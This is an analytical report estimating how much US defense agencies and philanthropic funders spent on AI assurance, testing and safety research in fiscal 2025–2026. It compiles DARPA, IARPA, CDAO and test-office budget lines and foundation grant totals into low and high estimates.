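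None of the eight belongs in the narrow count, though two could be included by mistake. Human Social Systems dealt with modeling tools for social science, although its plan to measure their "accuracy, robustness, and efficiency" sounds like assurance. HACCS is a closer call because DARPA wanted "safe and reliable" autonomous agents that could enter networks of hijacked computers, find the hostile software and disable it without damaging anything else. A similar $19 million program in fiscal 2025 would double the documented count for that year. But the purpose of HACCS was to defeat hostile networks, so its safety work is better treated as testing inside a larger program.

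Counting whole projects instead of programs would inflate the total far more. The AI project that included Assured Autonomy received $69.2 million in fiscal 2018 and $96.9 million in fiscal 2019, and DARPA requested $161.2 million for fiscal 2020. DARPA attributed the requested increase to new AI programs in general. Congress had also added $25 million to the project in fiscal 2019 for "Foundational and Applied Artificial Intelligence", a label that doesn't mention assurance. Congress made a similar addition of $15 million to a mathematics and computer science project in the basic research volume. DARPA requested $220.8 million for that project for fiscal 2020, including $65.5 million for Human Social Systems, Synergistic Discovery and Design, and World Modelers.

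### AI Next and AI Forward

DARPA's campaign totals are much larger and better known than its program budgets. DARPA announced AI Next, a campaign that has since ended, as a multi-year investment of $2 billion in new and existing programs. Forecast International writes that DARPA devoted the $2 billion in 2018, but that cannot mean a single year's spending, since even Georgetown's highest estimate for DARPA's AI research was $1.4 billion a year.

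Spread evenly over an assumed five years, AI Next's funding would come to $400 million a year, compared with Georgetown's component sum of about $530 million for DARPA's AI research. On those figures, counting AI Next as assurance would mean counting most of DARPA's AI research as assurance.

That research was wide-ranging. A DARPA strategy presentation (2018), dated a few weeks after the AI Next announcement, includes assurance for machine learning alongside faster security clearances, brain control of prosthetic limbs, AI hardware and common-sense reasoning. It also includes cyber-hunting at scale, the program that cost $21.8 million in fiscal 2019. Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy appear too, so some of DARPA's AI money went to assurance, but the presentation gives no way to work out how much.

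AI Forward, a later DARPA initiative, is harder to exclude because trustworthiness is its central theme. Granted AI (2026) puts it at $310 million in the fiscal 2025 budget and places CLARA under it, but Granted AI is a commercial grant-search service, not a budget book. Even if the figure is right, some of the money may fall outside the narrow count. A program can contribute to trustworthy AI by making a system reason better, learn from less data or work more smoothly with people, but the narrow count includes it only if its stated purpose is to justify confidence in the system.

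ANSR's $19 million is 6% of AI Forward's $310 million. If AI Quantified and SABER each cost $27.3 million that year, the most expensive case in the table above, the three programs would total $73.6 million, or 24%. Other parts of AI Forward may well qualify as assurance, so the share could be higher. But the initiative's general theme is not enough evidence to count the remaining $236 million.

### TrojAI and BENGAL

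IARPA does not publish budgets for its programs, including TrojAI and BENGAL. BENGAL (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations) studies the weaknesses of large language models, including ways to make them mislead the analysts who use them. Both programs belong in the narrow count.

Contract awards are the natural substitute for a missing budget, but they measure spending imprecisely. An award covers several years, and its headline value may be a ceiling rather than the amount spent. Another agency may sign the contract, as the Army Research Office did for TrojAI research teams, so a database can list IARPA's money as the Army's, and a researcher who searched for both agencies could count it twice. Awards to research teams also omit much of the cost of evaluation. TrojAI's evaluators had to train thousands of models, and agencies usually pay government laboratories for such work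 through interagency transfers rather than contracts.

Without a complete set of awards for TrojAI or BENGAL, SRI's ANSR award is a rough guide to their cost. If an IARPA program supports four to eight teams for four years and each team receives $5.4 million, the whole program would cost $21.6 million to $43.2 million, or $5.4 million to $10.8 million a year. The number of teams and the length are assumptions, and IARPA's awards may be larger or smaller than DARPA's. The same method gives at most $43.2 million for ANSR, close to the published $46.62 million, but only because the assumed number of teams happens to suit that program. Actual award totals for TrojAI and BENGAL should replace this estimate as soon as they can be assembled.

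TrojAI's fiscal 2025 cost is also uncertain, because the research may have ended some time before the final report appeared in 2026. The cost could be anything from nothing to a full year's spending.

The published intelligence totals cannot narrow these estimates because they do not break out IARPA's budget, let alone its spending on AI. Each year, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence discloses how much Congress provided for the National Intelligence Program, which funds the intelligence agencies' main civilian and national work, and the Pentagon discloses the total for military intelligence. For fiscal 2024, these totals were $76.5 billion and $29.8 billion. Each is rounded to the nearest $100 million, so the rounding error alone can be as large as $50 million, more than ANSR cost in four years.

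### Classified research at DARPA

DARPA also has classified programs. Its fiscal 2026 request included $974.0 million for a project numbered DAT-06, according to Forecast International's *DARPA’s Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization*. HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development* says the project "funds classified programs" and puts the program element that contains it at $1,733.5 million, so the project accounts for 56% of the element.

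Much of the request reflects a reorganization like the one that moved ANSR, though it looks like a sudden expansion because budget tables show no money for the element before fiscal 2026. The classified project continues the work of NET-06, a project in an older program element on networked warfare.

The share of DAT-06 that goes to AI assurance is unknown. It could be zero, since the public description doesn't mention AI. A 2% share would be $19.5 million, slightly more than ANSR received in its largest year. A 10% share would exceed the whole upper estimate for fiscal 2025. No public evidence favors any of these percentages, so the narrow count leaves the project out. DARPA may also fund classified work in other budget lines.

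### The narrow defense count for fiscal 2025

Fiscal 2025 is a better guide to spending than fiscal 2026, for which the only program figure is the $4 million requested for ANSR as that program neared its end. In fiscal 2025, ANSR was at full size, and the old AI project also contained work that matches AI Quantified and SABER. DARPA requested no money for that project's program element in fiscal 2026, so it must have funded those efforts through that element in earlier years.

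The low estimate in the next table uses ANSR's first-year cost for each of those two programs and the cost of four research teams for BENGAL. It assumes that TrojAI had finished. The high estimate uses the cost of the most expensive DARPA program in the fiscal 2019 table and the cost of eight teams for each IARPA program.

| Fiscal 2025, $ million | Published figures only | Low estimate | High estimate |
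|---|---|---|---|
| ANSR | 19.0 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| AI Quantified | No figure | 9.6 | 27.3 |
| SABER | No figure | 9.6 | 27.3 |
| BENGAL | No figure | 5.4 | 10.8 |
| TrojAI | No figure | 0.0 | 10.8 |
| Total | 19.0 | 43.6 | 95.2 |

The narrow defense count is therefore $19 million to $95 million. The lower end is almost certainly too low because it assigns no cost to programs that were under way. These five programs more likely cost between $44 million and $95 million. A single large program missing from the count could push the total past $100 million.

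Several efforts could count as assurance research. HigherGov describes one in DARPA's advanced technology element that sets ethical benchmarks for autonomous military systems. This is probably ASIMOV, a program that measures how hard the ethical decisions in a military task are and how ready a machine is to handle them. In the Moment, another DARPA program, studies when people should trust an algorithm with decisions such as which casualties to treat first. The AI project also pays for methods that let a damaged vehicle adjust its own controls and methods that transfer skills learned in simulation to real machines. Either method could reasonably count as reliability work or as ordinary engineering, depending on the purpose stated in its full description.

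The count omits CLARA, which began too late for fiscal 2025. It also omits any other IARPA assurance programs, classified research, and the work of the Army, Navy and Air Force laboratories. The laboratories may be the largest unclassified omission. In Georgetown's component sums, the three services' AI research cost 2.7 times as much as DARPA's, so even if only a small share went to assurance, it would be large compared with spending on ANSR.

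## How much does the Pentagon spend on testing the AI it buys?

The narrow defense count covers research into trustworthy AI, but the Pentagon also has to test the systems it buys. CDAO spends a modest amount on testing tools and guidance. The offices and ranges that test weapons of every kind have far larger budgets and spend an unpublished part of them on AI. The AI programs pay for the rest of the testing, and no budget line shows how much.

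The middle defense count adds the money that an outsider can identify, which raises the fiscal 2025 range from $19–95 million to $28–238 million. Only $28 million of this count comes from published costs, and the rest depends on assumptions.

CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) distinguishes four kinds of AI testing, which helps explain why the money is scattered. For a drone's image classifier, model testing means running the classifier on stored photographs and measuring its errors. Systems integration testing checks that it works reliably and securely on the drone. Human systems integration testing checks whether the operator understands what the classifier reports and makes good decisions with it. In operational testing, a crew flies realistic missions against a realistic adversary.

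Model testing mostly requires software, data and staff, so a central office can supply the tools for everyone. The other kinds of testing require the drone, its crew and often a test range, so the drone program and the range probably pay most of the cost.

### CDAO's budget lines

CDAO's money is spread over several program elements, and the main one has lost almost all its funding. The figures below come from the Department of War summary of research programs. Those for fiscal 2026 include money from the 2025 reconciliation law.

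| $ million | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDAO main line | 330.3 | 14.1 | 11.2 |
| CDAO intelligence line | 10.3 | None | None |
| CDAO Activities (Responsible AI) | 8.9 | None | None |
| Joint All-Domain Command and Control | 413.2 | 568.6 | 2,109.9 |
| Alpha-1 Development Activities | 48.5 | 645.9 | 1,469.8 |
| Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities | None | 387.2 | 481.8 |

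The main line fell by 96% in one year, but CDAO's work can hardly have shrunk that much, and much of the money probably moved to two other lines. Alpha-1, the next line in the official table, grew by almost $600 million in the same year. Another line, Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities, appeared for the first time, and CDAO's fiscal 2025 plans already included an operation with the initials EPC. The summary has no project-level detail to confirm that the money moved there.

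HigherGov's *JADC2 Development and Experimentation Activities* describes the command-and-control line as an effort, led by CDAO, to improve commanders' decisions and make military data easier to share. The line is easy to count as testing by mistake because its full name ends in "Development and Experimentation Activities". Some of the experiments may well test AI, but that is not the line's purpose.

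### The reported $139.9 million

*Breaking Down the DOD's Chief Digital & AI Office Budget for FY25* (Martin, 2026), an article on the trade news site ExecutiveGov, reports that the Pentagon was dedicating $139.9 million to the office. The article is dated August 2026 but invites readers to a conference in March 2025, so Martin was probably working from the budget request rather than final figures.

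$139.9 million is far too low to be the office's total. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)* lists a request of $371.8 million for the main budget line alone, and the official summary shows that line ended up with $330.3 million. No CDAO line in that summary comes to $139.9 million in any year.

The figure is more likely the cost of one project within the main line. According to HigherGov, CDAO moved its intelligence line's resources into a new project called "AI/ML Scaffolding" in fiscal 2025, and Martin's list of initiatives begins under the same unusual phrase. If the two are the same project, it accounted for about 38% of the main line's request.

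Martin describes nine efforts but gives no cost for any of them. Four are clearly assurance work. A fifth, Responsible AI, is also assurance work and has its own budget line.

| Effort | What it does | Assurance? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and assurance-case guidance | Writes test frameworks, language model benchmarks and guidance on assurance cases | Yes |
| JATIC | Builds shared software for testing models | Yes |
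| COBRRA | Monitors models after deployment | Yes |
| Test infrastructure studies | Identify missing test facilities and weak cybersecurity | Yes |
| Responsible AI tools | Support governance, auditing and detection of bias | Yes, with a separate line |
| DREAM | Develops reference designs and data policies | No |
| EPC operations | Deploy and retrain models at scale | No |
| Perceptor | Maintains software and supports its users | No |
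| Smart Sensor | Develops autonomous sensors and navigation without GPS | No |

JATIC builds on DARPA's GARD research into deliberate deception of AI systems. With techniques from this kind of research, a tester can alter photographs slightly and see how much change makes a classifier fail. JATIC also produces model cards, short documents that record a model's purpose and the data that went into it.

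COBRRA's software checks for data drift while an AI system is in use, including on small devices in the field. Data drift, which no test before deployment can settle, occurs when the data a system receives no longer resembles its training data. For example, a classifier trained on summer photographs may do well until the first snow.

If all nine efforts cost the same, each would receive $15.5 million, and the four assurance efforts without a separate line would total $62.2 million. That total is probably too high, because developing autonomous sensors is likely to cost more than writing guidance or studying gaps in test facilities. The main line also received 11% less than requested, and the same percentage cut would reduce the $62.2 million by about $7 million.

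The Responsible AI line, which pays for similar software and guidance, gives a lower estimate. If JATIC and COBRRA each cost $8.9 million, as that line did, and the guidance and studies cost very little, the four efforts would total about $17.8 million. Neither estimate is strong, but together they suggest assurance took between 13% and 44% of the $139.9 million. A project breakdown from the official justification book should replace both estimates.

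### The Responsible AI line

CDAO's Responsible AI division has the clearest assurance budget in the Pentagon. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities* describes the division as the department's lead for AI assurance. It runs an online AI Assurance Portal and develops the Responsible AI Toolkit, which has modules for uses such as autonomous weapons and generative AI. The division tests the toolkit with military and foreign partners and revises it after each trial.

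The division also supports a red-teaming program for the most advanced AI models. The program is closer to the work of civilian safety institutes than most Pentagon testing is. The budget description does not list the program's cost separately.

The line received $12.4 million in fiscal 2023 and $13.0 million in fiscal 2024. Congress provided $9.3 million for fiscal 2025, though the latest official summary lists $8.9 million. The Pentagon requested nothing for fiscal 2026, but HigherGov's description still lists objectives for that year and mentions plans to consolidate the funding and pass key capabilities to other parts of CDAO. The work may have continued under another heading, perhaps with less money.

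Some of the $8.9 million pays for committee work, such as co-chairing a NATO group on AI assurance. The middle count includes the whole amount because assurance is a stated purpose of the budget line, and nobody outside the department can tell how much goes to meetings and how much to software.

### CDAO's move under the research chief

CDAO now reports to the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the move in a memo dated August 14, 2025. He presented the move as a way to speed up the department's adoption of AI.

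The Pentagon published its fiscal 2026 request, which had no money in the Responsible AI line, on June 30, 2025. That was more than six weeks before the memo, so the move did not cause the line to disappear.

The fiscal 2027 request is the first that the Pentagon prepared after the move. The main line's request is $2.9 million below its fiscal 2026 total, while Alpha-1's more than doubles. Both lines remain in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's part of the budget. The public figures therefore show CDAO's AI money growing rapidly after the move, but they do not show whether any of it went to testing.

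Cameron Stanley, who heads CDAO, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that the department's generative AI platform had more than 1.2 million users and had deployed over 60,000 AI agents. His *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) gives no amount for testing any of them. He mentions tests of drone swarms and says companies benefit from testing systems in live military settings, which suggests that CDAO treats much of its testing as part of development.

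### The offices that test every kind of weapon

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic trials of the military's major systems. The Test Resource Management Center develops test technology and invests in test ranges. A separate office oversees developmental testing. The three offices' main research budget lines totaled almost $1.7 billion in fiscal 2025, about 18 times the upper end of the narrow count.

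| $ million | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test office, whole account | 348.7 | 336.1 | 112.4 |
| Developmental test office | 36.2 | 37.0 | 35.1 |
| Test and Evaluation Science and Technology | 304.6 | 1,674.1 | 3,834.1 |
| Central test investment | 803.8 | 807.5 | 1,153.8 |
| Joint Mission Environment Test Capability | 192.3 | 439.7 | 234.7 |

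Counting all this money as AI assurance would seriously overstate what the Pentagon spends on it. Almost a third of the operational test office's fiscal 2025 money, $109.6 million, went to live fire testing, which examines the damage that weapons do and how well vehicles and their crews survive it. The ranges test missiles, radios and aircraft, many of which contain no AI. The official summary lists no separate AI amount for any of the five budget lines.

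In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Its budget did not fall as fast. The Department of Defense's fiscal 2024 summary lists $276.6 million for the office in fiscal 2022 and $446.1 million in fiscal 2023, and its fiscal 2026 summary lists $336.7 million in fiscal 2024. A month after the order, the Pentagon requested $416.1 million for fiscal 2026, including $98 million in mandatory money. Congress provided $336.1 million, and the Pentagon's plan for the reconciliation money allocates nothing to the office's account.

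The large cut comes in the fiscal 2027 request, which is two-thirds below the fiscal 2026 amount. Live fire testing would drop from $108.1 million to $11.0 million, and a $76.5 million line for test activities and analyses would disappear. A small part of the cut is a transfer of $9.0 million for live fire testing to the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

The effect on AI testing is unclear. The operational test office's 2024 manual on testing AI-enabled systems left out generative AI until procedures for it matured. A much smaller staff may take longer to write those procedures and will have less time to review each program's test plan. But the programs and the services' own test agencies pay for most of the trials, so a smaller oversight budget does not necessarily mean fewer tests.

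By contrast, the Test Resource Management Center's three lines in the table rise from a total of $1.3 billion for fiscal 2025 to $5.2 billion in the fiscal 2027 request. Most of the increase is in Test and Evaluation Science and Technology, which would grow more than twelvefold in two years. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2023) describes this program as a way to turn new technology into test equipment and methods, with help from industry's advances in simulation and networking. That description could cover work on testing autonomous systems, but also work on a better sensor for tracking missiles.

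In Georgetown's search of the fiscal 2020 budget books, 287 of 2,312 research components, or 12%, matched the AI terms. As a rough estimate, if 12% of the Test and Evaluation Science and Technology program's funding went to AI, that would be $37.8 million in fiscal 2025. This figure belongs only in a high estimate, because the Georgetown search did not cover the program and a share of components can differ greatly from a share of dollars. The same share of the fiscal 2027 request would be $476 million, but the increase comes entirely from the larger request and is not evidence of more AI spending.

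### An Army project on trusted AI

The armed services' budgets rarely list AI testing by name. One Army project that comes close is Counter AI Applied Research, which HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies* lists as a new start in fiscal 2026. The project is meant to develop "mechanisms for trusted AI/ML" and to counter adversaries who attack AI systems.

The whole program element received $13.7 million that year and also paid for unrelated work, including software to predict supply needs, so the new project must have cost less than that. The project is research, not testing, so it belongs in the narrow count for fiscal 2026. It adds nothing to the fiscal 2025 count because it had not begun.

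The Army requested no money for this program element or its two other AI research lines in fiscal 2027. The three together had $68.2 million in fiscal 2026. As with DARPA and CDAO, the work may have moved to other lines, which would make the new project difficult to follow.

### Testing inside AI programs

Much of the Pentagon's AI testing probably happens within the programs that build or buy the systems. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School's acquisition symposium, gives the example of an AI targeting aid for an Army ground combat vehicle. The office that manages the vehicle normally manages the aid too, and the vehicle's program shapes the contract and test plan. The cost of testing the aid then becomes part of the cost of the vehicle.

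The services may also pay for similar tests more than once. Courtney imagines that the Air Force has certified an AI system that predicts maintenance problems in aircraft engines, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ship turbines. The Navy's testers would not have to accept the Air Force's evidence or even review it. They would run their own evaluation, and if their data used different labels, they would have to reformat it first. Some repetition is sensible because ship turbines differ from aircraft engines. But the services have no common standard for how much evidence is enough, so the Pentagon could spend more on testing without learning much more about the system.

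Security approvals add to the cost. Courtney writes that software routinely takes three to six months or longer to get permission to run on a military network. In the Army, approval for the main network does not cover use in the field, which requires a separate assessment. Checking whether a system can withstand attack is assurance work, but part of the money for it comes from the budgets of network and cybersecurity staff, which do not list AI testing.

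A January 2026 memo from Hegseth could raise or lower spending on testing. It calls for the latest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and it creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. Testing every new model thoroughly would cost more than testing one a year, but waiving some tests would save money. According to Courtney, the memo says that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

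### What share of a program's cost goes to testing?

Knowing the share of a program's cost that typically goes to testing would help to estimate the cost of this hidden testing. Missile defense is a useful comparison because its budget lists development and testing separately for certain systems. The shares below are calculated from Department of War figures for fiscal 2025.

| Missile defense program | Development line, $ million | Test line, $ million | Testing as a share of both |
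|---|---|---|---|
| Midcourse defense | 739.1 | 39.8 | 5% |
| Terminal defense | 287.4 | 25.3 | 8% |
| Aegis ships | 653.6 | 113.9 | 15% |
| Sensors | 226.7 | 95.6 | 30% |

The Missile Defense Agency also has a general test line of $355.5 million. Together, its test lines came to $630.1 million, or 8% of its $8.1 billion research budget. Adding the $601.5 million it spent on targets raises the share to 15%.

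These figures leave out any testing that contractors do under the development lines, so the true shares are probably higher. The figures also vary a lot from year to year. The general test line nearly tripled to $989.1 million in fiscal 2026, mostly because of reconciliation money, so the increase is weak evidence that missile defense became harder to test.

The shares are a poor guide to AI. A missile test can use up an interceptor and a target, whereas testing a classifier on thousands of stored photographs can cost little more than the computing, the labeling and the testers' time. That would make testing a smaller share of cost for AI than for missiles. But an AI model may change every few months, usually faster than an interceptor design, and each change can require another round of tests, which would make the share larger.

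Any testing percentage for the wide defense count should apply only to the AI part of a program's budget, which budget books seldom show separately. Suppose a vehicle program costs $100 million, of which $10 million pays for an AI targeting aid (both figures are invented). At the 15% found for Aegis, testing the aid would cost $1.5 million. Applying 15% to the whole vehicle would give $15 million, most of it for testing the engine, armor and gun.

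### What Congress has ordered

Recent defense authorization texts create new AI testing requirements. An authorization act sets policy and approves programs, but the money usually comes through a separate appropriations act.

The fiscal 2026 act became law on December 18, 2025. Courtney reports that section 1533 required the Defense Secretary to set up a team on AI model assessment and oversight by June 2026. The team must write a department-wide framework covering performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and ethical principles. A common framework could reduce the repeated evaluations Courtney describes. Other sections require protected environments where staff can experiment with AI, and a policy on AI-specific threats such as tampering with models or extracting their contents. Courtney gives no budget for any of these duties.

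A House subcommittee proposed further measures in May 2026. The draft text, which was not yet law, appears in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. One section would create a program to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Another would require the Pentagon to update its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI that influences decisions to use force, with new requirements for testing and for rapidly revalidating systems. The committee's summary gives no dollar amount for either section.

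The draft would also require the Test Resource Management Center to build a digital catalog of test facilities across the country, including those that universities and companies own, within 180 days of enactment. The center could open regional test hubs. The catalog would show where AI can be tested, but it would not have to list costs.

Two other proposals would affect how visible the spending is. The research chief would review the budgets for basic, applied and advanced research and certify whether they are adequate. That review would cover Test and Evaluation Science and Technology, but not CDAO's main line or Alpha-1, which belong to a later stage of development. The draft would also let programs pay for software from any of the department's main appropriations at any point in the software's life. This may help software teams, who would no longer have to match each task to a particular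 appropriation, but it would also make spending on AI testing harder to trace, because more of it could come from procurement or operating funds instead of the research budget.

### The middle defense count for fiscal 2025

The Responsible AI line is the only addition to the narrow count with an official figure. The low estimate also includes $17.8 million for CDAO's testing tools and guidance, and assumes that none of the general testing budgets went to AI.

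The high estimate includes $62.2 million for the CDAO tools and guidance. It also applies Georgetown's 12% share to the funding for Test and Evaluation Science and Technology and to the $275.4 million for the operational and developmental test offices. The $275.4 million excludes live fire testing.

| Fiscal 2025, $ million | Published figures only | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
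| Narrow defense count | 19.0 | 43.6 | 95.2 |
| Responsible AI line | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| CDAO testing tools and guidance | No figure | 17.8 | 62.2 |
| AI share of Test and Evaluation Science and Technology | No figure | 0.0 | 37.8 |
| AI share of the two test offices | No figure | 0.0 | 34.2 |
| Total | 27.9 | 70.3 | 238.3 |

Estimates range from $28 million to $238 million. The true figure is more likely to be above $70 million than below it, because the programs without published costs also spent money.

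The largest omission is the center's two other budget lines, which pay for test ranges, equipment and the networks that connect them. These lines totaled $996.1 million in fiscal 2025, so every 1% that went to AI would add $10 million. A 12% share would add $124 million and bring the high estimate to about $362 million. That share seems too high for fiscal 2025, when CDAO was still planning to study which AI test facilities the Pentagon lacked and which investments to make.

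## How much do philanthropic funders give to AI safety?

Philanthropic funders committed roughly $500 million to AI safety in 2025. Between $167 million and $233 million of that was probably for alignment research. Most of the money came from Coefficient Giving. The published figures for 2026 are more than three times as large, but many of them are planned amounts.

The table below, from the November 2026 edition of Manifund's bulletin, includes the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and moves most of its money by recommending grants to them. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, and Astralis pools money from well over a dozen donors, mainly for work in Europe and Asia. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the new Lightcone Commons, part-time evaluators advise a few rich funders on how to divide their money.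 The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) looks for gaps that need money quickly. Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt finance, mostly supports academics. The GTR fund is the grant program of Jan Beckers, a German technology investor.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | 2026 expected, $ million | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own statements during the year |
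| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate; no grant list yet |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target on a hiring page since taken down |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | "Up to" this amount, for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | 100 | Over $60 million raised by August, the rest planned |
| SFF | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Expected size of its first round |
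| AISTOF | 15 | 40 | Private communication to Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate; awards not yet announced |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Ten months of grants, extrapolated |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not given | 10 | One year's share of €50 million over three to seven years |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Ten months of grants, extrapolated |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Mostly money left by the fund it replaced |
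| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

### Coefficient's three totals for 2025

Coefficient accounts for 72% of the 2025 column, so an error in its row would affect the total more than errors in all the other rows. Three different totals for its 2025 giving are in circulation.

Coefficient Giving lists its grants by fund. In October 2026, the public list for its Navigating Transformative AI Fund showed 189 grants for 2025, worth $324.3 million. Its GCR (global catastrophic risks) Opportunities Fund showed another 43, worth $85.0 million. Manifund adds the two to get $409.3 million. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $351 million in 2025.

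All three can be true. The $324.3 million covers one fund's published grants, and the list seems incomplete. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reports more than 200 grants for technical AI safety alone, but the list shows only 189 for the whole AI fund, which also pays for governance and training. Some grants may be unpublished or in another fund, or Coefficient may count grants differently in the letter and the list.

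The $409.3 million probably includes money for work other than AI safety. Manifund counts all of the second fund, whose name covers catastrophic risks of every kind.

Coefficient's $351 million figure covers only AI and can include grants that Coefficient has not published. It is $26.7 million more than the total of the AI fund's list. The difference could come from unpublished grants, or from the GCR Opportunities Fund if a little under a third of that fund went to AI. Coefficient's description of the figure doesn't mention governance or policy. If the figure excludes governance and policy grants, more than $26.7 million of it must have come from outside the AI fund's list.

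The public lists also keep changing. In the two weeks to October 1, 2026, the GCR Opportunities Fund's total for 2025 fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, apparently because Coefficient re-dated or reclassified some grants. Of the three figures, $351 million is the best for AI safety, and the other two serve as lower and upper bounds.

A commitment can also cover several years of work, which makes it more like a federal obligation than a payment. In 2025 Coefficient gave BlueDot, a training organization, $25.6 million over three years. Longterm Wiki (2026), which copies grant records from funders' sites, lists $28.7 million over three years for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, dated September 2025. If the two groups spend the money evenly over the three years, about $36 million of the combined $54 million will pay for work after the first year.

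### Money that passes through two funders

Regranting, in which one funder gives money away through another, causes only a tiny amount of traceable double counting for 2025. AISTOF made $1.75 million of its grants through Manifund's platform, so that money is in both rows. Coefficient's grant to BlueDot causes no double counting within 2025, because BlueDot gave away less than $10,000 that year. It does cause some in a total for both years, because BlueDot began making grants on a large scale in 2026.

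Mixing funders' figures with recipients' announcements would cause a larger error. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the group's supporters in 2025. Adding that $30 million to the funders' own totals would count Coefficient's $28.7 million twice.

The overlaps grow in 2026, though they remain small next to the total:

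| Possible overlap in the 2026 column | At most, $ million |
|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz's share of SFF's main round | 29.0 |
| BlueDot's grants, if Coefficient financed all of them | 11.0 |
| Moskovitz's tentative share of the first Lightcone Commons round | 5.0 |
| Money left in the Long-Term Future Fund, passed on to Lightcone Commons | 2.8 |
| AISTOF's grants through Manifund, to November 1 | 2.8 |
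| Total | 50.6 |

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of Coefficient's money through their foundation, Good Ventures. His gifts through SFF and Lightcone Commons are double counted only if Coefficient's $1 billion also includes them, which is unclear. The overlap is clearer for the Long-Term Future Fund. EA Funds is closing it and has started the Transformative AI Fund to replace it, so some of the same dollars may count both as the old fund's last grants and as part of the Lightcone Commons round. Removing every possible overlap in the table would lower the 2026 total by less than 3%.

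Money that donors give on advice is harder to trace. Longview and Coefficient both advise outside donors, and in 2025 Coefficient directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, across all its causes. If a donor works with both, some of the same money could appear in both rows. This overlap could be at most $60 million in 2025, the full amount in Longview's row.

### The philanthropic total for 2025

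SFF also supports biosecurity, longevity and other causes. Based on what the recipients do, between $28.2 million and $30.6 million of its 2025 recommendations were for AI, with a midpoint of $29.4 million. Manifund's table also leaves out the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that made eight grants worth a total of $7.1 million in 2025. Astralis has no 2025 figure, but it gave more than $30 million to over 15 groups in its first 18 months, and some or all of that may have been given in 2025.

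| 2025, $ million | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 324.3 | 351.0 | 409.3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Macroscopic | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| SFF | 29.4 | 29.4 | 35.0 |
| AISTOF | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Future of Life Institute | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Manifund, without AISTOF's grants | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
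| Astralis Foundation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 |
| Total | 481.2 | 507.9 | 601.8 |

The philanthropic part of the wide civilian count is therefore about $508 million for 2025, with a range of $481 million to $602 million. Some of the rows are less certain than their decimal places imply. For example, AISTOF's $15 million is largely a guess, because it publishes almost nothing about its yearly giving. The range leaves out private donors who publish no grants, so the true total could be higher.

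### How much of it is alignment research?

The closest thing to an official breakdown is one line in Berger's letter, which reports that Coefficient's giving for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is about 45% of the $351 million. The rest went to security, fieldbuilding and perhaps other AI work.

The grant to FAR.AI and another large one to Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, give some idea of what the technical money buys. Coefficient gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Redwood is known for research on AI control, meaning ways to use a model safely even if it is working against its users. If both grants belong to the technical total, they make up 41% of it.

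Redwood's grant is for alignment research, but FAR.AI's also covers other work. FAR.AI planned to use its new funding to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, start a technical governance team, train at least 20 fellows a year and hold more workshops. The $157 million therefore includes some money for governance and training. It may also exclude some research funding, since a fieldbuilding grant can pay a trainee's salary during a research project.

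The definition of alignment research matters even more. In one count of Coefficient's public list for 2024, evaluations and benchmarks accounted for about 68% of the technical grants. They belong in the narrow count when they advance the science of evaluating models, but some people would reserve "alignment" for work on making models safer. If the share had been the same in 2025, about $50 million of the $157 million would have gone to other work, including interpretability and robustness. The share has probably changed, because Coefficient invited proposals on several priority research directions in early 2025.

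Schmidt Sciences adds $10 million, all of it for research projects in AI safety science. The other funders in the central estimate gave $146.9 million and don't publish a comparable split between research and other work. Without their money, the total for alignment research is $167 million. If they spent 45% of it on research, as Coefficient did, the total would rise by $66 million to $233 million.

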